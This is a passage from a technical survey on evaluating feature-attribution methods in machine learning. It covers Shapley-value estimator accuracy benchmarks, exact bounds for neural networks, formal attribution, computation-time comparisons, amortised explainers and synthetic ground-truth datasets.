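| IME, adaptive | 2.11 | 0.0100 | 703 |
| Multilinear sampling by feature, adaptive | 1.90 | 0.0071 | 500 |

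Errors can't be compared across columns, because each column is in squared units of its own model's output. Paired KernelSHAP was the most accurate on the two smaller models, and the adaptive methods were the most accurate on the largest. Chen and colleagues suspected that when a model has many features, many of them barely matter, and that adaptive methods save runs on those features. To test this, they added 100 irrelevant features to the diabetes data. Every estimator converged more slowly, but the adaptive ones slowed the least.

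Pairing cut KernelSHAP's error to an eighth of its unpaired value on the mortality model but only to three quarters on the diabetes model, perhaps because more of the diabetes model's interactions involve three or more features. Pairing can also increase the error when KernelSHAP uses few sets. With 500 sets on the blog model, the error was over 500 million with pairing and about 400,000 without it, probably because 250 pairs give only 250 equations, too few to determine 280 scores.

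A test on one prediction from each of three models of the same kind is narrow. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider one, with 15 tasks of 13 to 111 features and 30 predictions per task. The models include image classifiers, a language model, tree ensembles and TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tabular data. For tasks with up to 20 features, exact values can be calculated from precomputed model outputs, since 20 features have only about a million combinations. The tasks with more features all use tree ensembles, for which interventional TreeSHAP provides the reference values.

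Most of the newer estimators in this test fit an approximation of the value function to the sampled outputs and return the approximation's Shapley values. KernelSHAP, the simplest, fits a linear function. Leverage SHAP also fits a linear function, but it samples pairs of feature sets without repetition and chooses set sizes by their influence on the regression. Regression MSR fits a tree ensemble, and OddSHAP fits a polynomial. SVARM instead averages the sampled outputs directly, as permutation sampling does.

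The new method, ShapleyOG, fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for untried feature sets and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then runs the model being explained on the pair of sets expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values, and repeats. ShapleyOG chooses which sets to run, while Chen and colleagues' adaptive methods decide only how many runs each feature gets.

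OddSHAP and ShapleyOG fit only the "odd" part of the value function, which is half the difference between a set's output and its complement's. The remaining part cannot affect Shapley values because it is the same for a set and its complement. Whatever a feature adds to that part when features are added in one order, it subtracts in the reverse order, so its average contribution is zero. Fitting only the odd part halves the number of data points without losing any information about the Shapley values.

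To make tasks comparable, Rundel and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared size of the exact attribution. An explainer that returned zero for every feature would score 1, and the attribution from a single order in the running example, (0.6, 0, 0.3), scores 0.67. The table gives this normalised error in millionths for five of the tasks, as a geometric mean over the 30 predictions. The budget is measured in feature sets.

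| Task (features) | Budget | ShapleyOG | OddSHAP | Regression MSR | Leverage SHAP | KernelSHAP | Permutation | SVARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, language model (14) | 512 | 7,400 | 8,400 | 8,200 | 9,400 | 14,000 | 46,000 | 28,000 |
| | 2,048 | 490 | 720 | 450 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 11,000 | 3,900 |
| | 8,192 | 21 | 32 | 21 | 76 | 200 | 3,100 | 370 |
| Photographs, DINOv2 (16) | 512 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 13,000 | 28,000 | 96,000 | 81,000 | 28,000 |
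| | 2,048 | 650 | 1,200 | 760 | 4,200 | 15,000 | 16,000 | 4,100 |
| | 8,192 | 57 | 74 | 37 | 500 | 2,500 | 3,900 | 490 |
| Forest fires, TabPFN (13) | 512 | 52,000 | 63,000 | 87,000 | 41,000 | 62,000 | 340,000 | 70,000 |
| | 2,048 | 7,100 | 9,200 | 8,900 | 5,500 | 8,000 | 99,000 | 8,500 |
| | 4,096 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 1,500 | 1,300 | 2,100 | 53,000 | 2,500 |
| Census income, TabPFN (14) | 512 | 110 | 200 | 1,300 | 420 | 2,500 | 3,800 | 16,000 |
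| | 2,048 | 7.9 | 10 | 22 | 81 | 410 | 820 | 2,200 |
| | 8,192 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 6.1 | 39 | 210 | 230 |
| Crime, tree ensemble (101) | 512 | 2,100 | 21,000 | 82,000 | 10,000 | 77,000 | 34,000 | 4,200,000 |
| | 2,048 | 280 | 900 | 23,000 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 9,300 | 240,000 |
| | 8,192 | 51 | 150 | 4,000 | 370 | 3,300 | 2,100 | 20,000 |

Pooled over the 14 tasks with a full range of budgets, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192, and it matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the runs. Its lead was clearest on the five large tree ensembles, where it came first at every budget. It lost on some small tasks: Leverage SHAP was the most accurate on forest fires at every budget, and OddSHAP overtook ShapleyOG on census income at the largest budgets. Rundel and colleagues do not know which properties of a model cause this. A large budget also covers much of a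 small task, since 14 features have only 16,384 combinations and a budget of 8,192 covers half of them.

The KernelSHAP column is for the version without pairing, so it gives little information about the paired version, which did best on Chen and colleagues' two smaller models. In both benchmarks, unpaired KernelSHAP is usually more accurate than permutation sampling on small models and less accurate on some large ones.

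The choice of average can also change which method ranks best, because a geometric mean gives little weight to a few very bad explanations. On film reviews with a budget of 512, ShapleyOG has the lowest geometric mean, but Regression MSR has a lower arithmetic mean than ShapleyOG (0.017 against 0.020). The arithmetic mean is more useful to someone worried about an occasional badly wrong explanation.

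### Exact references for neural networks

All the exact values for more than 20 features in these benchmarks come from tree models, and methods that are accurate on trees are not always accurate on other models. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), which introduced OddSHAP, compared it with FFD-RD, a method that works only at certain budgets. At those budgets, FFD-RD was more accurate than OddSHAP on most of the tree models, but its performance fell sharply on a language model and an image model, so a benchmark made up only of trees would have ranked it too high.

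*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) extends exact references to larger neural networks by computing guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each Shapley value. Its algorithm uses bound propagation, a technique from neural network verification. It starts with a range for each input and calculates the range of each layer's outputs in turn, ending with the final output. One such calculation covers a whole group of feature sets.

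The running example needs only one split. What x₁ adds is 0.6 if x₂ is absent and 0 if x₂ is present, so across all sets it lies between 0 and 0.6, and the Shapley value must lie in that range as well. The algorithm then divides the sets into those without x₂ and those with it. Within each group the contribution is constant, so the upper and lower bounds meet. Each group carries half the total Shapley weight, and the value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. The algorithm never has to consider x₃ separately. In general, a group that fixes s features, r of them as present, has a total weight of

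1 / [ (s + 1) × C(s, r) ],

so no one has to add up the weights set by set. If the bounds are too wide, the algorithm splits again. In the worst case it ends up with one set per group, which is full enumeration.

How much this saves depends on the network. For a handwritten digit divided into 64 patches, Boetius and colleagues obtained exact values in 34 seconds. There are 2⁶⁴ combinations of patches, but large groups of them gave the same output. On networks for tabular data, they computed exact values with up to 25 features, while a standard enumeration program ran out of memory beyond 20. With 60 features, they could only bound each value to within 10% of the output being explained. That is loose, because the 60 values add up to the output and so average less than 2% of it. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, they obtained no tight bounds.

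Boetius and colleagues used their exact Shapley values to measure the error of estimators on three networks. Leverage SHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as it had been in smaller tests. TreeMSR, which uses a tree ensemble as a stand-in for the model, had erratic accuracy across datasets. Earlier tests on large tree models had not revealed this weakness.

### A different exact target

Researchers can compute some attributions other than Shapley values exactly. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, define one using logic instead of game theory. They look for minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A feature's formal attribution is the share of these sets that contain it.

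One of their examples is a small tree ensemble that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000. For one person there are two minimal sets, education with working hours and education with marital status. Education is in both sets, so it scores 1. Working hours and marital status are each in one of the two, so they score 0.5 each, and every other feature scores 0. LIME and SHAP both gave weight to the person's family relationship, which is in neither set, and neither method ranked education first.

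Yu and colleagues then compared LIME and SHAP with formal attribution on 11 tabular datasets. They took the absolute values of the scores, rescaled them, and measured how closely the rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. The averages ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP. They concluded that both methods are "quite erroneous". In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) call the use of Shapley values in explainable AI a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

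These scores do not measure estimation error, because even exact Shapley values can disagree with formal attribution. Suppose the three-feature model predicts yes when its output is above 0.5. Either x₁ or x₂ alone guarantees a yes, so the minimal sets are {x₁} and {x₂}, and the formal attribution is (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the cut-off is 0.8, the minimal sets are {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}, and the attribution is (0.5, 0.5, 1), so x₃ goes from least important to most important. The Shapley values of the output are (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) in both cases, because they divide up the number 0.9, which does not depend on the cut-off.

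Formal attribution also depends on disputable choices. Its guarantee has to hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur in practice, so it has its own out-of-distribution problem. It also counts a minimal set of two features the same as a minimal set of ten, although a variant that corrects for size gave almost identical results in Yu and colleagues' experiments. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls formal attribution an "unbiased" measure of influence, but in the statistical sense any exact calculation is unbiased for its own target. Yu and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, where they make the case for computing formal attribution conditional on people agreeing that it is the correct measure. Shapley values need the same agreement, and a small estimation error is not evidence that they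 are the correct measure.

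## Measuring computation time

An evaluation budget counts model runs, while wall-clock time, the elapsed time of a computation on stated hardware, measures how long users wait. The number of runs depends only on the method and its settings, but wall-clock time also depends on the model, the machine and the code. For example, one run takes microseconds on a small decision tree and a sizeable fraction of a second on a large language model. The two measures can rank methods differently because some methods can run the model on many inputs at once, and others do a lot of arithmetic between runs.

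### Counting model runs

A forward pass calculates the model's output from an input. A backward pass calculates the gradient of that output with respect to every feature at once. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists how many inputs each method in the library sends through the model. For each prediction, gradient times input and DeepLIFT send one input. Integrated Gradients sends one per step, feature ablation sends one per feature, and Shapley sampling sends one per feature for every random order. The removal methods need only forward passes, while the gradient methods also need backward passes.

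In a network made up mostly of matrix multiplications, a backward pass to the inputs takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Fifty steps of Integrated Gradients therefore take roughly as much arithmetic as 100 forward passes. Leave-one-out removal needs one forward pass per feature and one for the unchanged input, so it takes more arithmetic than Integrated Gradients only with more than about 100 features.

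With 20 features, the counts for one prediction are:

| Method and setting | Model runs | Type of pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | forward and backward |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | forward and backward |
| Leave-one-out removal | 21 | forward |
| Permutation sampling, 100 orders, one baseline | 1,902 | forward |
| KernelSHAP, 1,000 feature sets, one baseline | 1,000 | forward |
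| KernelSHAP, 1,000 feature sets, 100 background records | 100,000 | forward |
| Exact Shapley values by enumeration, one baseline | 1,048,576 | forward |
| Exact Shapley values by enumeration, 100 background records | about 105 million | forward |

Users can change several of these counts. Captum's *Layer Attribution* gives 50 as the default number of steps for approximating the integral. The library's PyPI download page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, recommends using more steps if the scores add up to a total far from the expected one. For KernelSHAP, the user chooses the number of feature sets and the number of background records, and the number of model evaluations is the product of the two.

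Some entries in Captum's matrix need correcting before anyone uses them to compare methods. For exact Shapley values, the matrix gives the number of model runs as the number of features times its factorial. With 20 features that is 4.9 × 10¹⁹ runs, which would take 1.5 billion years at a millisecond each. This count is correct for a program that goes through every possible order of the features and reruns the model each time. But the same 2²⁰ feature sets recur across those orders, so a program that stores each output needs only 1,048,576 runs, or about 17 minutes.

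The entry for DeepLiftSHAP is the number of steps times the number of examples, but the method has no steps. According to the same row, it averages DeepLIFT attributions over all pairs of an input and a baseline, so the count should be the number of baselines times the number of examples. The entry for NoiseTunnel, which averages attributions over noisy copies of an input, includes a factor for the number of features. That factor belongs there only if the underlying method removes features one at a time. With a gradient-based method, ten noisy copies of a 20-feature input need ten gradient calculations, not 200.

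For occlusion, the matrix lists one run per feature, but the number of runs depends on how far the covering square moves each time. A 16-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time has only 196 positions in a 224-by-224 photograph, which contains 50,176 pixels.

### From runs to seconds

A simple formula connects the two measurements. If a method needs R model runs, sends them in batches of B, and waits t(B) seconds for each batch, then

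time = ⌈R/B⌉ × t(B) + a,

where ⌈R/B⌉ is the number of batches, rounded up, and a is the time the method spends on its own arithmetic. Graphics processors (GPUs) work on many inputs in parallel, so a batch of 64 may take only a few times as long as a single input. Suppose a single input takes 10 milliseconds and a batch of 64 takes 40. A thousand runs then take 10 seconds one at a time but 0.64 seconds in 16 batches.

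Memory limits the batch size, and Captum has a setting that splits the steps of Integrated Gradients into smaller batches and processes them one after another. Adaptive estimators benefit less from batching because the choice of the next runs depends on earlier results.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, timed eight methods on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and each method scored the words in each review. They measured all the timings on a single RTX 6000 Ada GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory.

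| Method | Llama-8B (seconds per review) | Mistral-7B (seconds per review) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Gradient alone | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent, reduced settings | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

During a forward pass, the model calculates attention weights anyway, which set how much each word draws on the others. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines these weights with gradients. Value Zeroing blanks out the internal representation of one word at a time and reruns the model. ReAGent repeatedly replaces words with substitutes proposed by a second language model.

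The run counts explain much of the table. On Llama, gradient times input takes twice as long as reading the attention weights, as expected if a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass. DeepLIFT takes 50% longer than gradient times input, although both have the same entry in Captum's matrix. This is probably because DeepLIFT also has to run the model on the baseline, to compare each neuron's value there with its value on the input.

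Integrated Gradients takes only ten times as long as gradient times input despite its 16 steps, probably because Huang and Chan processed the steps in batches of eight. They chose 16 steps partly to save memory. If the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, 50 steps would take about 20 seconds on Llama, and Value Zeroing would take about twice as long as Integrated Gradients, instead of seven times as long. They also cut down ReAGent's settings to make it practical to run, so its measured time is a poor guide to how long the full method takes.

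The slow methods did not reliably produce better explanations. Huang and Chan blanked out words at random, with probabilities based on each method's scores, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. When they blanked out the high-scoring words, Value Zeroing averaged 0.766 on one of the two models, slightly worse than random scores at 0.779, and 0.516 on the other, slightly better than random at 0.499. On a larger 70-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores averaged 0.377, Value Zeroing 0.378, gradient times input 0.372 and Integrated Gradients 0.366.

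In the test that kept the high-scoring words instead, every method beat random scores on average. Gradient times input did slightly better than Value Zeroing on all three models, and on Llama-8B it took about a seventieth of the time. But Value Zeroing had the best average on Llama-8B in a third test, which deleted words in ranked order, so whether Value Zeroing is worth the extra time depends on the test.

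Grad-ELLM had the best average on all three models when the high-scoring words were removed, and it was almost as fast as reading the attention weights. However, for each dataset and model, Huang and Chan tried several settings for how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses and kept the one with the best faithfulness scores. The 0.32 seconds does not include this search, which also gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over the methods they ran at fixed settings.

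### When the estimator's own arithmetic matters

The accuracy tests in which OddSHAP and ShapleyOG did best gave every estimator the same number of feature sets, which ignores the time the estimators spend on their own arithmetic. That is reasonable if each model run is slow. With a fast model, fitting a complicated approximation to the outputs can take longer than producing them.

OddSHAP first fits a tree ensemble to the sampled outputs to find the important interactions, and then fits a polynomial containing them. With m feature sets and its standard settings, the polynomial has about m/10 terms. Pairing halves the number of data points to m/2. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* gives the cost of the polynomial regression as proportional to

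(m/10)² × m/2 = m³/200.

Increasing the budget tenfold multiplies the time for model runs by ten and the time for the regression by a thousand. When measured on a laptop, the regression took up nearly all of OddSHAP's own running time above 10,000 feature sets. With fewer than ten sets per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and computes Shapley values directly from the tree ensemble, and this step took the largest share of its own running time.

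The same paper tested how much this matters by adding an artificial delay of 0.001 to 1 second for each feature set. With a delay of one second, plotting the error against time gave almost the same curves as plotting it against the budget. With a delay of 0.001 seconds, differences in the estimators' own running times had more effect, but OddSHAP kept its lead at larger budgets.

Real models can be faster than that, especially when they process large batches. A rough calculation shows where the balance tips. If the computer does r operations per second and each set takes t seconds, the regression takes as long as the model runs when m³/(200r) = mt, which gives

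m = √(200rt).

With 10 billion operations per second and t = 0.001, this is about 45,000 sets, more than twice the largest budget in the tests. With t = 0.00001, it is about 4,500. These figures ignore constant factors, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* recommends capping the number of interactions when the budget is large.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, take a more direct approach that is also more expensive. KernelSHAP fits one score per feature, and PolySHAP adds a term for every pair of features, every triple and so on, up to a chosen size. With k terms in all, the regression costs roughly

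mk² + k³.

For 20 features and 10,000 sets, the cost rises steeply with the size of the interactions:

| Terms included | Number of terms | Regression cost (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Single features (KernelSHAP) | 20 | 4 million |
| And pairs | 210 | 450 million |
| And triples | 1,350 | 21 billion |

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, with paired sampling, KernelSHAP gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as PolySHAP with pair terms, provided there are enough sets to determine all the terms. In this example, adding the pair terms would therefore make the regression about 110 times as expensive computationally without changing the estimates. Triples do improve accuracy, but with 101 features there are over 170,000 terms up to triples. The largest budget that Fumagalli and colleagues tested was 20,000 sets, so PolySHAP can include only a small selection of these terms. They expect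 model runs to take up most of the total time in most applications, with the regression time becoming noticeable for small models.

### A fair timing protocol

QuadraSHAP is a fast method for calculating Shapley values on models with a particular structure, including tree ensembles and some kernel classifiers. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) describes its timing procedure in unusual detail, and its results show how much each choice in that procedure can change a comparison.

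The methods should all calculate the same quantity, because otherwise one could be fastest by calculating an easier one. In each of their benchmarks, Mohammadi and colleagues gave every method the same fitted model, inputs and value function.

Timing should start after a warm-up and stop when the calculation has finished. The first call to a GPU program often includes one-off work such as compiling code and reserving memory. A GPU call can also return control to the main program while the calculation is still running, so stopping the timer when the call returns can give too short a time. In their GPU benchmark of tree methods, Mohammadi and colleagues made three warm-up calls and then nine timed ones, and waited for the GPU to finish after each call. They repeated this for models trained with three random seeds and reported the median of the three seeds' medians.

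The batch size should match the intended use, because it can change which method is faster. On a forest of 32 trees with 100 features, XGBoost's GPU explainer took 1.5 milliseconds for a batch of 64 predictions and QuadraSHAP took 2.1. That was the only one of 18 combinations of model and batch size in which XGBoost's explainer was faster. On a single tree with 16,384 leaves and a batch of ten, QuadraSHAP was 62 times as fast as XGBoost's explainer. A bank that scores thousands of applications overnight and a doctor who waits for one explanation could reasonably choose different methods.

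Every method should run on the same hardware, or the comparison should at least be between complete systems. QuadraSHAP on a GPU was up to 3,579 times as fast as TreeGrad-Shap, a closely related method that runs only on a CPU. Mohammadi and colleagues warn against attributing this speedup to the algorithm, since the devices and programming languages also differ.

The same caution applies to their comparison with sampling methods on text classifiers with 5,000 features. For film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes website, QuadraSHAP took 0.29 seconds on a GPU. On an ordinary processor, KernelSHAP took 9.07 seconds and SamplingSHAP, the SHAP library's permutation-based sampler, took 0.85 seconds. In another of their tests, with the same classifier but a different value function, QuadraSHAP ran 3.4 times as fast on the GPU as on the processor. If that ratio carries over, QuadraSHAP would need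 about one second on the processor, which is about nine times as fast as KernelSHAP but slightly slower than SamplingSHAP.

Speed also has to be compared at equal error. In the film-review test, KernelSHAP and SamplingSHAP used 1,000 feature sets each. The median error on the worst-estimated feature was 0.097 for KernelSHAP and 0.129 for SamplingSHAP, or about a quarter and a half, respectively, of the largest attribution in a typical review. For QuadraSHAP, it was 0.000000025. The typical error of a sampling method falls with the square root of its budget, so reducing it from 0.097 to 0.001 takes about 9,400 times as many runs. At that rate, KernelSHAP would need about a day per review. The 31-fold difference in the measured times overstates QuadraSHAP's advantage with respect to hardware, but greatly understates it when accuracy is taken into account.

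Rounding can ruin the scores of a method that should be exact. On forests with 100,000 leaves and 100 features, Linear TreeSHAP, a faster variant of path-dependent TreeSHAP, took 67 milliseconds per prediction, about half the time of the next fastest method, excluding QuadraSHAP. But its scores missed their required total by about 700. On text classifiers with trees up to 100 levels deep, the standard path-dependent TreeSHAP's totals were off by about a billion, though it was accurate on a forest at most 20 levels deep. Anyone who uses a tree method as an exact reference should therefore check that its scores add up to the required total, especially for deep trees.

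Set-up time also belongs in the comparison, or at least in the description. Mohammadi and colleagues left out the time for constructing the explainer and compiling its code, but included the time for preparing each new batch of inputs. This favours QuadraSHAP, which converts the trees to a compact form once and keeps them on the GPU, while XGBoost's explainer rebuilds and transfers its version at every call. The mathematics is essentially the same in both methods. When Mohammadi and colleagues made both use eight points to approximate the same integral, QuadraSHAP was still faster in 16 of the 18 combinations, which they attribute to how the programs organise the work. This speed is a real advantage for a user who explains many predictions from one model, but the omitted set-up time may be most of the wait for someone who explains only one.

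### Paying once for many explanations

An amortised explainer is a second model, trained once to output attributions directly. It is an extreme case of a method that takes a long time to set up but little time per explanation. FastSHAP, which Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a neural network for this purpose without needing exact Shapley values as examples.

Training relies on the regression behind KernelSHAP. At each step, FastSHAP picks a training input x and a random feature set S, runs the original model with only those features present, and adjusts the explainer to reduce

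[ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ(x) ]²,

where the sum runs over the features in S, v(∅) is the output with no features present, and φ̂ᵢ(x) is the explainer's score for feature i. The random sets follow KernelSHAP's weights, and a correction makes the scores add up to the right total. KernelSHAP solves this regression from scratch for every input, while FastSHAP trains one network to solve it for all of them. A new explanation then takes one forward pass through the explainer and no further search over feature sets.

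Whether this saves time depends on how many explanations the user needs. With a slow method, N explanations take N × slow time. With an amortised explainer, they take training time + N × fast time. The two are equal when

N = training time / (slow time − fast time).

Suppose training the explainer takes two hours and each explanation then takes 0.01 seconds. Compared with a method that takes 9.07 seconds per explanation, as KernelSHAP did on the film reviews, the explainer saves time overall after 795 explanations. Compared with one that takes 0.29 seconds, it needs about 25,700. If the other method is as fast as the explainer, the explainer never makes up its training time. Retraining the original model usually means retraining the explainer, so N should count only the explanations needed between updates.

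The formula assumes that both methods are accurate enough. Users can reduce KernelSHAP's error on a particular prediction by running the model more times, but an amortised explainer's error is fixed once training ends and may be larger on inputs unlike the training data. A fair test compares the explainer's output with long KernelSHAP runs or exact values on inputs held out from training, and includes the time spent tuning the explainer.

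### When speed changes the target

Model-specific methods can be much faster than model-agnostic ones while calculating the same values. LinearSHAP and interventional TreeSHAP both give exact marginal Shapley values, so on linear and tree models there is little reason to estimate the same values by sampling.

QuadraSHAP extends this to models whose output is a product with one factor per feature, or a sum of such products. Suppose feature j multiplies the output by uⱼ when present and by 1 when absent. Then its Shapley values are

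φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − t + t uⱼ) dt,

where the product runs over every feature j other than i. Here t is the probability of including each of the other features, and each bracket is that feature's average factor. Multilinear sampling estimates the same average by drawing random sets, but the product structure makes it possible to calculate it directly. For n features the integrand is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so a weighted sum of its values at n/2 well-chosen points (rounded up) gives the exact integral. Fewer points are often enough, and QuadraSHAP calculates in advance how many will keep the error below a chosen limit.

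In the running example, where x₁ adds 0.6(1 − t) on average, the single point t = 0.5 gives the exact value. Mohammadi and colleagues explained a survival model with 396,065 features for brain tumour patients. The exact calculation used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on an RTX 5090 GPU. Allowing an error of up to one millionth reduced this to at most 53 points and 0.36 seconds. Neither time includes finding the points and their weights.

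Sometimes the fast calculation works only for a different output. For logistic regression, QuadraSHAP explains the odds, p/(1 − p), because exact Shapley values for the probability p are #P-hard to compute. Scores for the two outputs are not interchangeable. A rise in p from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 8 to the odds, but the smaller rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90, so a feature responsible for the second rise could rank far higher on the odds scale.

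Gradient methods for neural networks are fast, usually because they compute something other than Shapley values, which are NP-hard to compute exactly for these models. In the running example, gradient times input needs one forward and one backward pass, while enumeration needs eight forward passes, but only enumeration returns the Shapley values.

Some methods have names that are misleading about which values they converge to. Captum describes GradientSHAP as approximating SHAP values by averaging gradients at random points between the input and randomly chosen baselines. With a single baseline and no added noise, its result approaches Integrated Gradients as the number of samples grows. A longer run therefore won't make it converge to the Shapley values on functions such as min(x₁, x₂), where Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ.

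## Experiments in which the important features are known in advance

Exact Shapley values are a poor standard for comparing Integrated Gradients with LIME, because neither method is designed to compute them. To test every kind of method on one task, researchers often arrange for certain features to matter and then check whether each method finds them. They score the methods against a reference attribution, which can come from data generated by a formula, real data with a planted feature, or a model whose weights the researchers set themselves.

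### Data generated from a formula

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) describes XAI-Bench, a software library that generates tabular data. The library draws the features from a chosen distribution, typically a normal distribution in which each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 and every pair has the same correlation ρ. It then calculates each label from a known formula, such as a weighted sum of the features. The user trains an ordinary model on these records and explains its predictions.

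XAI-Bench uses the trained model's conditional Shapley values as the reference, not the label formula. It calculates them from the known feature distribution, which nobody can do reliably on real data. When the features are normally distributed, the conditional distributions are simple. Given x₂, x₁ has mean ρx₂ and variance 1 − ρ². The score, called GT-Shapley, is the correlation between a method's attributions and these Shapley values, so 1 is perfect and random attributions score about 0.

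Liu and colleagues tested six main methods, all model-agnostic. For two of the three tests below, they generated new records with the same correlations as a real dataset.

| Method | Neural network, ρ = 0.5 | Decision tree, simulated wine data | Decision tree, simulated forest-fire data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.945 | not reported |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.745 | 0.779 |
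| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.685 | 0.804 |
| L2X | −0.014 | −0.108 | 0.031 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | −0.064 | 0.105 |

SHAPR ranked first partly because it estimates conditional Shapley values, the same quantity as the reference, while SHAP treats the features as independent and so estimates marginal values. As with weight and body mass index, conditional values can be nonzero for a feature that the model does not use. Even exact marginal values will therefore usually score below 1 here.

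Liu and colleagues also scored each method by how well its attributions matched the change in output when one feature at a time was replaced by its conditional average. Scores generally fell as the features became more correlated, and LIME's fell by up to about 90% at ρ = 0.99. Some of that fall probably comes from how the score is defined. At ρ = 0.99, each feature can be predicted almost exactly from the others, so replacing it barely changes the output. The attributions are then compared with this small change, which depends on the part of the feature that the others cannot predict.

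Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) later confirmed that correlation between features matters. They ran five methods on XAI-Bench and found that correlation affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. MAPLE, which fits a local linear model, did better than the Shapley-based methods when correlation was high. Quality also fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME.

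The choice of method still matters, because correlation between features can change which one is best. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, added up the feature effects in each explanation and measured how well the total reproduced the model's predictions on unseen data. With independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, which show a model's average output as one feature varies. On real data with dependent features, SHAP did best. A ranking of methods on synthetic data with independent features is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on real data.

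### Truth about the data and truth about the model

Unlike XAI-Bench, some benchmarks take their reference answers directly from the formula that generated the labels, so they can score a correct attribution as wrong.

Suppose every label is y = x₁ + x₂, where both features are 0 or 1, and x₂ equals x₁ in every record. A decision tree can predict every label from x₁ alone by returning 2x₁. At the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, leave-one-out removal and marginal Shapley values both give (2, 0), which is right for this tree because x₂ never affects its output. The label formula gives (1, 1). When attributions are scored against the formula, the correct one has a mean squared error of 1, and (1, 1) has an error of 0 even though it gives half the credit to a feature the tree doesn't use.

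A model can be highly accurate and still ignore a feature used to generate the labels. If x₂ differs from x₁ in 1% of the records, a tree that ignores x₂ still explains about 99% of the variance in the labels. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the synthetic data in OpenXAI, another benchmark, because its reference attributions may not be correct for an imperfectly trained model.

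A model can depend on a feature that is statistically unrelated to the label. Suppose x₁ is a brightness reading that is the sum of a signal and glare, x₂ measures the glare alone, and the label is the signal. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts the label perfectly. If signal and glare are independent, x₂ has no statistical association with the label, but the model needs it to remove the glare from x₁. A reference that assigns zero to every feature unrelated to the label would penalise a method for correctly reporting that the model uses x₂.

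Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish truth about the data (which features are responsible for the label) from truth about the model (which features influence its prediction, even if it has learned something spurious). They choose truth about the model and measure it by intervention. They start with FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with removable parts such as beaks and wings. They remove one part, run the model again and take the drop in output as the part's importance. The FunnyBirds training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered image is not an out-of-distribution input.

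Because this reference comes from the model's own outputs, the model doesn't need to perform well. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues converted the birds' outlines into time series and trained a classifier on them. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was only 0.63, but they could still calculate how much each part affected its predictions.

For the value function, Liu and colleagues recommend marginal averages when explanations need to be "true to the model" and conditional averages when they need to be "true to the data". Because x₂ reveals x₁ in the copied-feature example, conditional Shapley values split the credit equally between the two features, as the label formula does.

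### Planting a feature that the model must use

A planted feature can still serve as the reference if the researchers check that the model relies on it. Yang and Kim made an early attempt at this, called BAM, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019). They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for each pairing. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

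Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy to 9.7%, about as good as guessing among ten classes, while the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. The pasted object should therefore get more attribution in the object network than in the scene network. BAM does not specify how much more, so it tests only relative importance.

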